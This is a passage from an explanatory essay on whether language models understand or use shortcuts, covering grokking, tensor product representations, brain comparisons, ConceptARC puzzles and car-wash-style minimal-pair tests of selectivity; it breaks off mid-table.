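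Beckmann and Queloz warn against reading too much into a game with 64 squares and no hidden information. The network also seemed to rely less on its record in the last few moves, perhaps because simpler rules were enough by then. But the experiment does refute the general claim that a network trained to predict sequences can learn only which items tend to follow which.

### Grokking

The clearest example of principled understanding comes from an even smaller network. Researchers trained it to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. On this clock, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 is one full turn plus 13. They trained it on some of the 12,769 possible sums.

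A model trained on some sums and tested on others soon got every practice sum right but did badly on the rest, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the practice sums, its accuracy on the other sums rose sharply to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking", after Robert Heinlein's word for deep understanding.

By examining the network's internal numbers, the researchers worked out what it had learned. It treated each number *a* as an angle, 2π*a*/113, on a circle. It then added two angles, *x* and *y*, with formulas from school trigonometry:

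cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

Angles wrap around by themselves, so the network never had to subtract 113. To pick an answer, it gave every candidate *c* a score that was highest when the angle of *c* matched the angle of the sum. One circle is not precise enough for this. If the right answer, 13, scores 1, then 12 and 14 score 0.998. The network therefore used five circles that turn at different speeds, and added up the scores:

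score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

where *k* is the speed of each circle. Faster circles separate neighbouring numbers better but have false peaks. At double speed, for example, 69 also scores 0.998. But at single speed it scores almost −1, so it loses once the scores are added.

The researchers also switched off different parts of the network at different stages of training, to test memory and the circle method separately. The circle method was already forming while the network still did badly on new sums. The jump came later, as the memorised answers faded. Weight decay removed them. It adds a penalty for large internal numbers, so storing thousands of separate answers incurs a heavy penalty. Without such a penalty, the networks did not grok.

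It is hard to call this method a shortcut, because turning through two angles in succession is addition on a clock. Sceptics can more plausibly object that the achievement is narrow. The network can handle any two numbers on its clock, but nothing suggests that it could adapt to a clock with 114 hours. Beckmann and Queloz call this "crystallized" understanding, which stays fixed once training ends, unlike the "fluid" ability to work out a new rule on the spot. Large models also seem to do ordinary addition with a messier mix of methods.

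By contrast, the networks in Zhao and colleagues' letter task failed on new combinations. The adding network's training probably included each number in many different sums, and it penalised memorisation, so the network's success gives some support to the objection that the letter task's training was too narrow.

### The binding problem

A model that represents cats, dogs and chasing still has to represent which animal does the chasing. If it only added the words' vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector, because the order of addition doesn't matter. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, the question of how a network ties each item to its position.

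BERT wrongly judged that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge". Thomas McCoy and Tal Linzen, two of the researchers who found this error, have since worked with Paul Soulos and Paul Smolensky to study how newer models solve the problem. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that networks develop on their own something close to the tensor product representation, a scheme that Smolensky published in 1990.

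The scheme divides a structure into fillers, which are its elements, and roles, which are their positions. In "cats chase dogs", the filler "cats" has the role of subject and "dogs" has the role of object. Each filler has a vector *f* and each role a vector *r*, and the vector for the whole structure is

*W*(Σ *fᵢ* ⊗ *rᵢ*) + *b*

The tensor product, ⊗, multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, giving one grid for each filler-role pair. Σ adds the grids together. *W* then stretches and rotates the result into a vector of the right length, and *b* shifts it.

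Two-letter strings show how this preserves order. Let the fillers be single numbers, A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, and let the roles be (1, 0) for first place and (0, 1) for second. Leaving out *W* and *b*,

CA = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1)

AC = 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (1, 3)

Adding the letters without roles would give 4 for both CA and AC. Now let *W* turn (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*, *x* − *y*), and let *b* add 10 to each number. CA becomes (14, 12) and AC becomes (14, 8). The letters are no longer recognisable, but the numbers still encode their order, and a network can easily undo the stretching and shifting.

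The formula also predicts that changing the first letter from C to B subtracts (1, 1) from the final vector, whatever the second letter is. A network could instead give every string its own arbitrary vector, and then no choice of *f*, *r*, *W* and *b* in a scheme like this would fit them all.

### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

McCoy and colleagues test the proposal with a method they call DISCOVER. They start with a network that can already do a task, such as reversing a list of letters. The network's encoder turns the list into a vector, and its decoder turns the vector into the answer. The researchers choose possible roles, such as each letter's distance from both ends of the list. They then train the formula by adjusting *f*, *r*, *W* and *b* to bring its vectors as close as possible to the encoder's. Finally, they give the decoder the formula's vectors instead of the encoder's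 and count how often it still gets the whole answer right.

In ten networks that reversed lists, it did so at least 99.98 percent of the time. The method worked almost as well for three other types of network and for two other tasks, copying a list and interleaving letters from its two ends. When the researchers gave every letter the same role, which discards the order of the list, the decoders did badly. A scheme that defined a letter's role by its two neighbours did worse than the scheme based on distance, even though it had 729 roles and the distance scheme had only 21.

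The researchers next tested seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. These models have no single vector for a sentence, so the researchers used the vector of the full stop, where information about the sentence might collect. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the network was always right, even when they gave it the formula's vectors instead.

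For more complicated sentences, the formula's vectors worked better than the real ones. The separate network reconstructed 71 percent of sentences exactly from vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96 percent from the formula's imitations. McCoy and colleagues think the model's own vectors contain a noisy version of the structure, which the formula cleans up. They conclude that networks are close to, but not exactly, symbol systems, which manipulate separate items by rules. But because a separate network reconstructed the sentences, this experiment does not show that the seven models use the structure themselves.

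They therefore looked more closely at one of the seven, OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They replaced its vectors for the whole of each problem, in every layer, and let it answer. These are the model's scores with its own vectors:

| Domain | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Solve problems such as 7 + −6 × 3 | above 96% |
| Logic | Choose the conclusion that follows from two premises | 76% |
| Computer code | Predict the output of a short Python program | above 96% |
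| Language | Turn an active sentence into a passive one | 94% |
| Language | Change the past tense to the present | above 96% |
| Language | Turn a statement into a yes/no question | above 96% |

With the formula's vectors, the average score on every task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of these figures. The best results came from roles specific to the task, such as "adjective attached to the object", and from assuming that each word's vector also records the words before it.

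### Moving "clever"

A good imitation could still owe its success to something other than the parts the researchers had in mind, so they also tried changing one part at a time. Take the sentence "The clever doctor helped the lawyer". According to the formula, its vector contains a piece for "clever" in the role of the subject's adjective. The researchers can subtract that piece and add one for "clever" as the object's adjective:

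new vector = old vector − *W*(*f* ⊗ *r*₁) + *W*(*f* ⊗ *r*₂)

where *f* stands for "clever", *r*₁ for its old role and *r*₂ for its new one. The model should then behave as if it had read "The doctor helped the clever lawyer". In GPT-OSS they had to make such changes in every layer, and at later words as well as at "clever" itself.

Across 31 kinds of edit, GPT-OSS gave the intended answer 90.3 percent of the time on average. When the researchers moved an adjective in a sentence that the model had to put into the present tense, it gave the intended answer 98 percent of the time. They also moved relative clauses, such as "who helped the doctor", from one noun to another, which sometimes required changing a verb in the answer from singular to plural, and the model was right in 95.8 percent of cases. In arithmetic, they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should change the answer from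 −14 to −34. Edits of this kind succeeded 97.8 percent of the time.

Perhaps the edits only told the model that a word was now in eighth place instead of fifth. To check, the researchers used pairs of sentences such as these:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

Moving "popular" to "librarian" shifts the word from fifth to eighth place in both sentences, but the grammatical change is different. If only the place mattered, the edit made for one sentence would work equally well on the other. This transfer worked at most 7 percent of the time with phrases like "behind the tutor", but up to 61 percent of the time with relative clauses, so word order seems to play some part in those.

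Another experiment tested whether the network combines fillers and roles systematically or has a separate code for each combination. The researchers withheld some combinations, such as C in third place, from the formula's training and then tested it on them. If each combination had a separate code, no method could do better on *n* unfamiliar combinations than assigning the leftover fillers to the leftover places at random, which has a 1 in *n*! chance of being right, or one in six for three combinations. The formula beat this baseline for nearly all the networks and tasks, though not for GPT-OSS's arithmetic.

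McCoy and colleagues caution that their formula describes the vectors but does not explain how a network produces them. They chose the roles by hand, and a successful formula may contain distinctions that the network does not make. They studied only one large model in detail, on tasks that a simple conventional program could do perfectly. Such a program also keeps track of subjects and objects, but few people would say that it understands the sentence. So the study is much better evidence that a model keeps track of how a sentence fits together than that it understands what the sentence is about.

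It also leaves a puzzle, because in earlier experiments, networks trained on sentences in which "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. A network that binds words to roles systematically should not make these mistakes. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop orderly vectors only for the combinations they have encountered. If so, a model could have the structure its defenders describe and still fail on new combinations, as sceptics predict.

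### Comparisons with the brain

Other research suggests that who did what to whom has only a small influence on a model's vectors. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, tested BERT, the smallest GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, all older models trained only to predict words. They compared sentences such as these:

- The lawyer saved the author.
- The author was saved by the lawyer.
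- The author saved the lawyer.

The first two describe the same event, but the models gave more similar vectors to the first and third, which have the same grammar and opposite meanings. Further tests found little sign of the roles elsewhere in the main vectors, but some attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another, captured them reliably.

Information can be present even when its influence is low. In the two-letter example, suppose the roles had nearly the same vector, (1, 0.1) for first place and (1, −0.1) for second. CA would then be (4, 0.2) and AC would be (4, −0.2). Their similarity is 0.995 on the usual measure, where identical directions score 1, but the sign of the second number always shows the order.

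The two groups also looked for different things. The language tasks given to GPT-OSS used active sentences, so the subject was always the one who acted. A model could do well on these tasks by representing subjects and objects, without separately representing who acted and who was acted on. Denning and colleagues found the older models weak on passive sentences, in which the subject is the one acted on.

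*Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2026) compares models with people directly. The researchers scanned the brains of 30 people while they read 108 sentences. Many used nearly the same words in different roles, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". For every pair of sentences, the researchers measured how similar the brain activity was and how similar a model's vectors were. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of similarities, which would be 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

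Over all 5,778 sentence pairs, every model the paper discusses had a positive correlation with activity in the brain's language regions. The 918 pairs with many words in common were harder. On these, averaging the vectors of the separate words, which ignores word order, gave a correlation of −0.204. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, averaged −0.045. Two systems that explicitly label the roles in a sentence did best, at 0.070 and 0.047.

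Fodor and colleagues say that this casts doubt on the claim that transformers represent sentence meaning as the brain does. The doubt seems justified, although even the best correlations were small. But a model could organise sentences differently from a brain and still understand them, as Block's Martians would. The researchers also asked people to rate how similar the sentences were in meaning. These people presumably understood the sentences, yet their ratings also had almost no correlation with the brain activity on the 918 harder pairs.

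The system that scored 0.070 also depended on a transformer language model. To build it, the researchers used GPT-4 to label each word's role in the sentence and so work out who did what to whom.

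## The case that the choice is a false one

GPT-4 could answer the question about Alice's sisters with one set of numbers and fail with another, while a small network found a method of addition that works for every sum on its clock. Some researchers see no conflict between such findings. They argue that one model may both understand and rely on tricks, and that its mistakes may not mean what the same mistakes would mean in a person.

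### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that every intelligent being can be ranked on a single scale. On such a scale, a system that makes a mistake no child would make must rank below a child. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them.

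Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 40 on everyday questions, and system B scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, both average 65. If mathematics counts for 70 percent, A leads by 75 to 63, but if everyday questions count for 70 percent, B leads by 67 to 55. We can't determine which weights are right by examining A or B.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and that of AI systems "strange". Because these systems work so differently from people, we should expect them to combine superhuman ability with errors that few people would make, even within one subject. For example, the psychologist Chaz Firestone noted in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that programs that easily solved college-level mathematics problems could fail at 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. People have odd gaps too, such as falling for optical illusions, and nobody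 takes this as evidence that we lack general intelligence.

Whether a single scale is useful depends partly on how strongly different abilities correlate. If systems that did better at one thing nearly always did better at everything else, one number would summarise them well, however arbitrary the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue from research on people and animals that such correlations are often weak, but they do not measure them in language models. Results on the problem about Alice's friends are some evidence that the correlations are weak in language models too, because several reasoning models that did very well on competition mathematics did badly on it.

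However, their argument is about general intelligence, while the dispute about tricks is often about a particular answer. Even if we call a model strange, we still don't know whether it worked out how many friends Alice has or guessed from a cue.

### Tests that set out to make models fail

In adversarial testing, researchers look for inputs that make a system go wrong. For example, a change to a photograph that people hardly notice can make an image classifier switch its label from "daisy" to "jaguar". In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that classifiers had built "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occurring data". But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel take this to mean that the classifiers respond reasonably, but by an alien process.

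A sceptic need not accept this, because a rule based on a pattern people can't see may still be a shortcut even if the pattern is real, since the rule fails on the altered pictures.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's advice about testing is easier to defend. They say that a bizarre failure on one or a few tasks is not evidence against a system's general intelligence, and that a high IQ test score is not evidence of broad ability. An adversarial test can still reveal a real weakness. To find out how much the weakness matters, testers have to check whether it affects one wording, one type of problem, or everything that requires a certain skill.

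### Fair comparisons

People also fail at things they are competent to do. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they did not know the toys would fall. But when psychologists show them puppet shows, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, as if surprised. Firestone concludes that they know about gravity and drop toys for other reasons, perhaps because they control their hands poorly. A "species-fair" comparison allows for such limits. Researchers can give machines human constraints, give people machine constraints, or adapt the task to each.

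Millière and Rathkopf's *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that failing a test always shows a missing ability, when something else about the test may have caused the failure. In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

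The way a question is asked can also hide a model's ability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank asked models which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did, because answering questions about grammar is a separate skill.

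Another possible obstacle is too little computation. One experimental model can repeat its internal calculations before it answers. Its developers gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few rounds the model favoured "jars", but after more rounds it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks".

What counts as an obstacle is not always clear. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 matched or beat people at puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave GPT models and people the same kind of puzzle with a shuffled alphabet. People did about as well as before, and the models did much worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a program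 that runs code. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap. But people also had to keep track of positions, and a model that lacks a skill the puzzle requires cannot solve the puzzle by itself. The model may still be able to see the analogy, which researchers can test by giving it the tool.

Such help does not always work. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never learn to talk, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone says this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

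A comparison can also be unfair because it overestimates people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", or scoring machines against an inflated picture of human ability. For example, the sentence pairs that BERT failed on were hard for people too.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a second bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method unlike ours cannot be a general one. The network that adds by turning angles does not add as a schoolchild does, but its method works for sums that were not in its training data. However, they would not call a model competent at addition if it looked up sums in a huge table, because it could not handle a new sum.

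### Different methods for different questions

If a model uses a general method for one question and a shortcut for the next, "Does it understand?" has no single answer. Beckmann and Queloz allow for such a mixture. Millière and Rathkopf point out that even small networks trained on clock arithmetic can contain several algorithms at once, and that a cruder one may interfere with a better one.

Some of the best evidence about larger models comes from puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 such puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". The models were asked for the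 rule as well as the answer, and received the grids as text, with a number for each colour. OpenAI's o3 got up to 77.1 percent of the answers right. People, who saw pictures, got 73 percent.

One puzzle required the solver to return the colour in the middle of a row. Given a tool for running code, o3 stated that rule. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the numbers that occurred least often and returned the second smallest of them. Its rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, even though the numbers were only arbitrary codes for colours.

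When o3 had this tool and answered correctly, the rule it stated was wrong or unintended about 27 percent of the time, compared with about 19 percent for Claude and about 7 percent for people. The rule a model states may not be how it got its answer, but Beger and colleagues found that the stated rules matched the models' grids in over 90 percent of the cases they checked.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. People saw no colour codes, so they could not have misused them. Nobody has tested people on the version with numbers. The researchers also could not classify about 19 percent of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those rules had been faulty, the figure for people would have been about 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. It is unlikely that all of them were faulty, and people's rules mentioned objects and shapes much more often than the models'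 rules did.

When the puzzles were shown as pictures, the scores instead understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated that rule for 40.0 percent of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2 percent. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, for instance, which has little to do with finding the rule.

Even for a single puzzle, the question may not have one answer. Beger and colleagues gave each model the same 48 puzzles three times and classified each rule the model gave as intended, unintended or wrong. The classification stayed the same across all three attempts only 54 to 56 percent of the time.

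For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues created 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B had the best average, getting 63 percent of the grids right, but it scored 83 percent on puzzles about centres and 33 percent on puzzles about counting. Every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles.

Suppose a model gets 60 percent of all grids right. If it had a perfect method for 60 percent of the puzzles and always failed the rest, it would get all ten grids right on 60 percent of the puzzles. If it had a 60 percent chance on every grid, it would get all ten right on only about 0.6 percent (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). The best model fell between these extremes, as we would expect if some of its methods worked for only certain versions of a puzzle. But slips could also lower the figure. A model that had a perfect method for every puzzle but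 miscopied one grid in twenty would get all ten right on only about 60 percent of the puzzles.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked inside the models. Puzzles that involved the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, had similar internal representations, even when their rules were quite different. The models therefore seem to represent something general about the puzzles that they do not use reliably. The representations matched the operations more closely than the concepts, such as "inside and outside", that people had used to organise the puzzles.

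### Melanie Mitchell on measuring machine cognition

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, co-wrote the study by Beger and colleagues. (Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, is a different person.) In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell said many people call AI an alien kind of intelligence because it learns and reasons so differently from people, even though it learned from human language.

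When the interviewer asked what would count as evidence that a model understands, Mitchell said that "understanding" has many meanings and that there may be no single real kind. A chatbot can write a beautiful, coherent story and then fail in odd ways when asked about it, so it understands along one dimension but not another. Deep understanding might just be understanding along many dimensions.

Mitchell thinks AI researchers should borrow methods from people who study babies and animals, and proposes six principles:

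- Be aware of the tendency to see human qualities in anything that talks fluently.
- Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run control experiments.
- Vary the test questions to see whether the ability holds up.
- Investigate how the system gets its answers.
- Distinguish performance from competence.
- Study failures, and take negative results seriously.

One AI system did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers. In a simple control experiment, researchers removed the diagrams, and the system could still answer the questions because something in their wording gave the answers away.

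In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell describes how long it can take to get such experiments right. In 2007 researchers showed babies one puppet helping a climbing puppet up a hill and another pushing it down, and reported that the babies preferred the helper. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top, but only in the helping scene. When they made it bounce in both scenes, the babies showed no preference. The first group challenged this result, and in 2024 a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell would like AI researchers to check one another's work like this, and says they need more rigorous methods rather than harder benchmarks.

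In the interview, Mitchell also criticised the "tyranny of tasks", the philosopher Shannon Vallor's phrase for defining what AI can do by a list of separate tasks. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would take over radiologists' jobs within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists, although AI systems beat doctors on some benchmarks. Judging understanding task by task carries a similar risk, because a long list of results may not tell us what a model will do outside the tests. Mitchell hopes that research into the inner workings of networks will eventually show what kinds of mistakes they are likely to make.

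### What would count against this view

The main objection is that "strange but intelligent" can be used to excuse any failure, since right answers are counted as intelligence and wrong ones as mere strangeness. The word "alien" does not help much, since *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that it can refer to several different properties. To avoid the objection, people who hold this view have to say which results they do not expect to see.

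The argument about fair comparisons is fairly easy to test. Anyone who blames a failure on the test should name the obstacle, and the failure should go away when testers remove that obstacle. If a model still fails when it has clear instructions, examples, room to write out its steps and any tools it needs, it probably lacks the ability, as Nim did.

The argument against a single scale would be much weaker if one overall score predicted how well models did on new and unrelated tasks. The argument about mixed methods would be wrong if researchers found that one method explained nearly all of a model's answers. If that method was a shortcut that explained both the successes and the failures, as reading the questioner's head movements did for Clever Hans, the sceptics would be right. If it was a general method and the errors were only slips, those who say that models understand would be right.

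Predicting where the odd failures will occur would also help. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) suggests that models are weak where their training lacks a signal, because some brain functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. It lists metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, inferring the best explanation, social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence. Current benchmarks mostly do not measure these abilities. If better tests found that models were no weaker in these areas than in others, this explanation of the odd failures would be wrong.

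## Testing whether an answer follows the facts

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots about a car that needed washing and asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The question spread quickly, and IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* describes how sceptics on social media saw the answers as proof that AI is not very intelligent.

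The mistake looks like it came from a shortcut. Walking is usually sensible when the distance is short, and a model that relied on this rule would give this wrong answer. But one question can't show how a model reached its answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. Researchers have since built larger tests around the car wash question to find out whether models' answers depend on the key fact, that the car has to be at the car wash.

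### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

The best-known follow-up comes from Opper, a company that sells access to many language models through one service. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich describes how Opper asked 53 models the question with no other instructions. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 42 chose "walk" and 11 chose "drive".

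Opper then asked every model ten more times. Five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models. Another 33 were never right. The other 15 were right on some runs, including GPT-5, which was right seven times. Ten runs give only a rough idea of reliability, since a model that is right 90 percent of the time has about a one in three chance of getting all ten right (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

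Some of the right answers came with strange reasons. On the single run, Perplexity's model Sonar answered "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. On all ten later runs it gave the same reason but answered "walk". Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning was more relevant, but it also answered "walk", after noting that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash.

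Opper also had the company Rapidata put the same question and two options to 10,000 people. Only 71.5 percent chose "drive", about the same as GPT-5, and only seven models did better. The people who chose "walk" presumably knew that a car wash cannot clean a car that isn't there, so many of them were probably not paying attention. If everyone who read the question properly chose "drive" and everyone else picked at random, then 57 percent picked at random, because 0.43 + 0.57/2 = 0.715. Nobody knows the real proportion, but the result shows that people often get an easy question wrong even when they have the knowledge to answer it.

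Opper also sells tools for adding background information to prompts, the remedy Wunderlich recommends, so the company benefits if models look unreliable without help. But it has published the data from every run.

### Why "drive" is ambiguous

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that right answers are hard to interpret too. A model may answer "drive" because it has taken into account that the car must be at the car wash, or because it favours driving whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive. To tell these apart, we can ask whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card. A model that takes into account where the car must be will recommend walking, while one that always favours driving will still recommend driving.

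Most tests of this kind leave out the second question. For example, *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) gave eight models 100 brainteasers. One asked whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street, and another asked whether to walk or sail to a dock that repairs boats. The models averaged 40 percent on the category that includes these two, and GPT-4o got none of it right. The wrong answers are real failures, but a model that always chose the vehicle would get both of these questions right, so a high score on such questions would not show that a model had noticed that the vehicle needed to be at the destination. Tang designed the questions to be trivially easy for people but had no formal human results for comparison.

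Li and colleagues therefore use minimal pairs, which are two versions of a question that differ by one fact. In the Active version, an unstated requirement rules out the tempting option. In the Removed version, that requirement no longer applies. In one pair, the only change is from "couch" to "lamp". The better choice reverses because a couch is too heavy to carry and a lamp is not.

Call the option that respects the requirement, such as driving to have the car washed, the cautious option. Let *p*_A be the probability that a model chooses it in the Active version, where it is right, and *p*_R the probability that the model chooses it in the Removed version, where it is wrong. Selectivity, *S*, is the difference:

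*S* = *p*_A − *p*_R

Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions:

(*p*_A + (1 − *p*_R)) / 2 = (1 + *S*) / 2

Here are three examples. The second and third use results from the 100 pairs described below:

- A model that always answers "drive" has *p*_A = 1 and *p*_R = 1. Its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as for tossing a coin.
- Claude Opus 4.6 has *p*_A = 1.00 and *p*_R = 0.18. Its selectivity is 0.82 and its balanced accuracy is 0.91.
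- The people who rated the questions have *p*_A = 0.965 and *p*_R = 0.098. Their selectivity is 0.867 and their balanced accuracy is 0.93.

An ordinary test, which includes only Active questions, would give the first two the same perfect score. The size of this distortion follows from the definitions:

*p*_A − (1 + *S*) / 2 = ½ [*p*_R − (1 − *p*_A)]

The term *p*_R is how often the model applies the requirement when it shouldn't, and 1 − *p*_A is how often it misses the requirement when it matters. The ordinary score is therefore too high whenever a model makes the first mistake more often than the second. For Claude Opus 4.6, it is too high by ½ (0.18 − 0) = 0.09.

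High selectivity rules out a fixed preference for one option, but not every shortcut. A model that only associated couches with vans and lamps with carrying would still get the couch and lamp pair right. Succeeding this way becomes less likely as the pairs become more varied.

### Changing the distance

Li and colleagues also looked at how strongly models prefer one answer to the other. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the researchers could read off the exact probability of each answer. They scored each prompt by its log-odds:

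*s* = ln *p*(walk) − ln *p*(drive)

A score of 0 means the two answers are equally likely. At +2.2 the model is about nine times as likely to answer "walk" as "drive", and at −2.4 it is about eleven times as likely to answer "drive" as "walk".

With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ranged from +2.2 to +13.8. The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six, with an average score of −2.4.

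The researchers then moved the car wash to 14 different distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same with a coffee shop. Whether to walk to a coffee shop depends on how far away it is. Whether to drive to the car wash does not, so if the requirement settled the matter, the car wash curve would be flat and always below zero. Instead, every model's car wash curve fell with distance much as its coffee shop curve did, but started lower. These are three of the models:

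| Model | Coffee shop score at 10 m | Car wash score at 10 m | Prefers driving to the coffee shop from | Prefers driving to the car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B treated the need to bring the car as only one reason among others. When the car was needed, the model switched to driving at 2 kilometres instead of 5, but it should have chosen driving at every distance. GPT-OSS-120B correctly chose driving at every distance, but it had only a weak preference for walking even when the destination was a coffee shop 10 metres away, so the need to bring the car had to shift its preference only slightly.

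Li and colleagues conclude that in all seven models the requirement shifts the decision without controlling it. The evidence is strong for the six models that switched from walking to driving, because the switch itself was a mistake. It is weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, which correctly preferred driving at every distance. Its slope shows only that this preference grew stronger with distance, and a sensible person might also be surer about driving 5 kilometres than 10 metres. They report correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the two curves, but any two curves that fall steadily with distance will be highly correlated. The shift also varied with distance. For Qwen3-8B, it was 8.8 at 10 metres but averaged 4.9 over all distances.

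These models also had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. In Wunderlich's test, which also asked for a reason, GPT-OSS-120B was right in only one of ten runs. It was the best of the seven models in one set-up and close to the bottom in another, which is a good reason not to judge any model by the car wash question alone.

Other requirements had more influence. One variation included a cheaper shop, at various prices, that did not offer the service the customer needed. Five of the six models tested chose the right shop at every price.

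### Five hundred prompts

The car wash question might be unusual, so Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts about everyday decisions and gave them to 14 models. In 142 of the prompts, a hidden requirement ruled out the tempting option. The models answered these correctly 84.2 percent of the time on average, far more often than results on the car wash question would suggest.

The models were least accurate when some object had to be at the destination, as the car does, averaging 61.5 percent. Average accuracy was between 82 and 93 percent for the other four types of requirement, such as whether a shop offers the service or whether a person can carry the load. In 19 scenarios, the researchers wrote strong, medium and weak versions of the same tempting cue, and accuracy rose from 70 to 76 to 84 percent as the cue got weaker.

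The set also includes 141 rewritten prompts in which the requirement no longer applies. Models averaged only 73.9 percent accuracy on these, which suggests that they were applying requirements that weren't there. But the rewrites often changed much more than one fact, and the original and rewritten prompts differed in length by about ten words on average, so the researchers needed more closely matched pairs to be sure.

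### One hundred pairs

For the stricter test, CORE-100, Li and colleagues started with 141 candidate scenarios. Five people judged each version of every scenario, and no one saw two versions of the same one. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five chose the intended option in each version and two other people agreed that only the intended fact had changed. They also dropped scenarios that people found unnatural or were unsure about. This left 100 scenarios, each with two versions that differed in length by at most two words.

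Ten models answered every question seven times in July 2026. The researchers had fixed their main analysis in advance, and a simple program, not another language model, read off the answers. The table ranks the models by selectivity:

| | Cautious option when right (*p*_A) | Cautious option when wrong (*p*_R) | Selectivity (*S*) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
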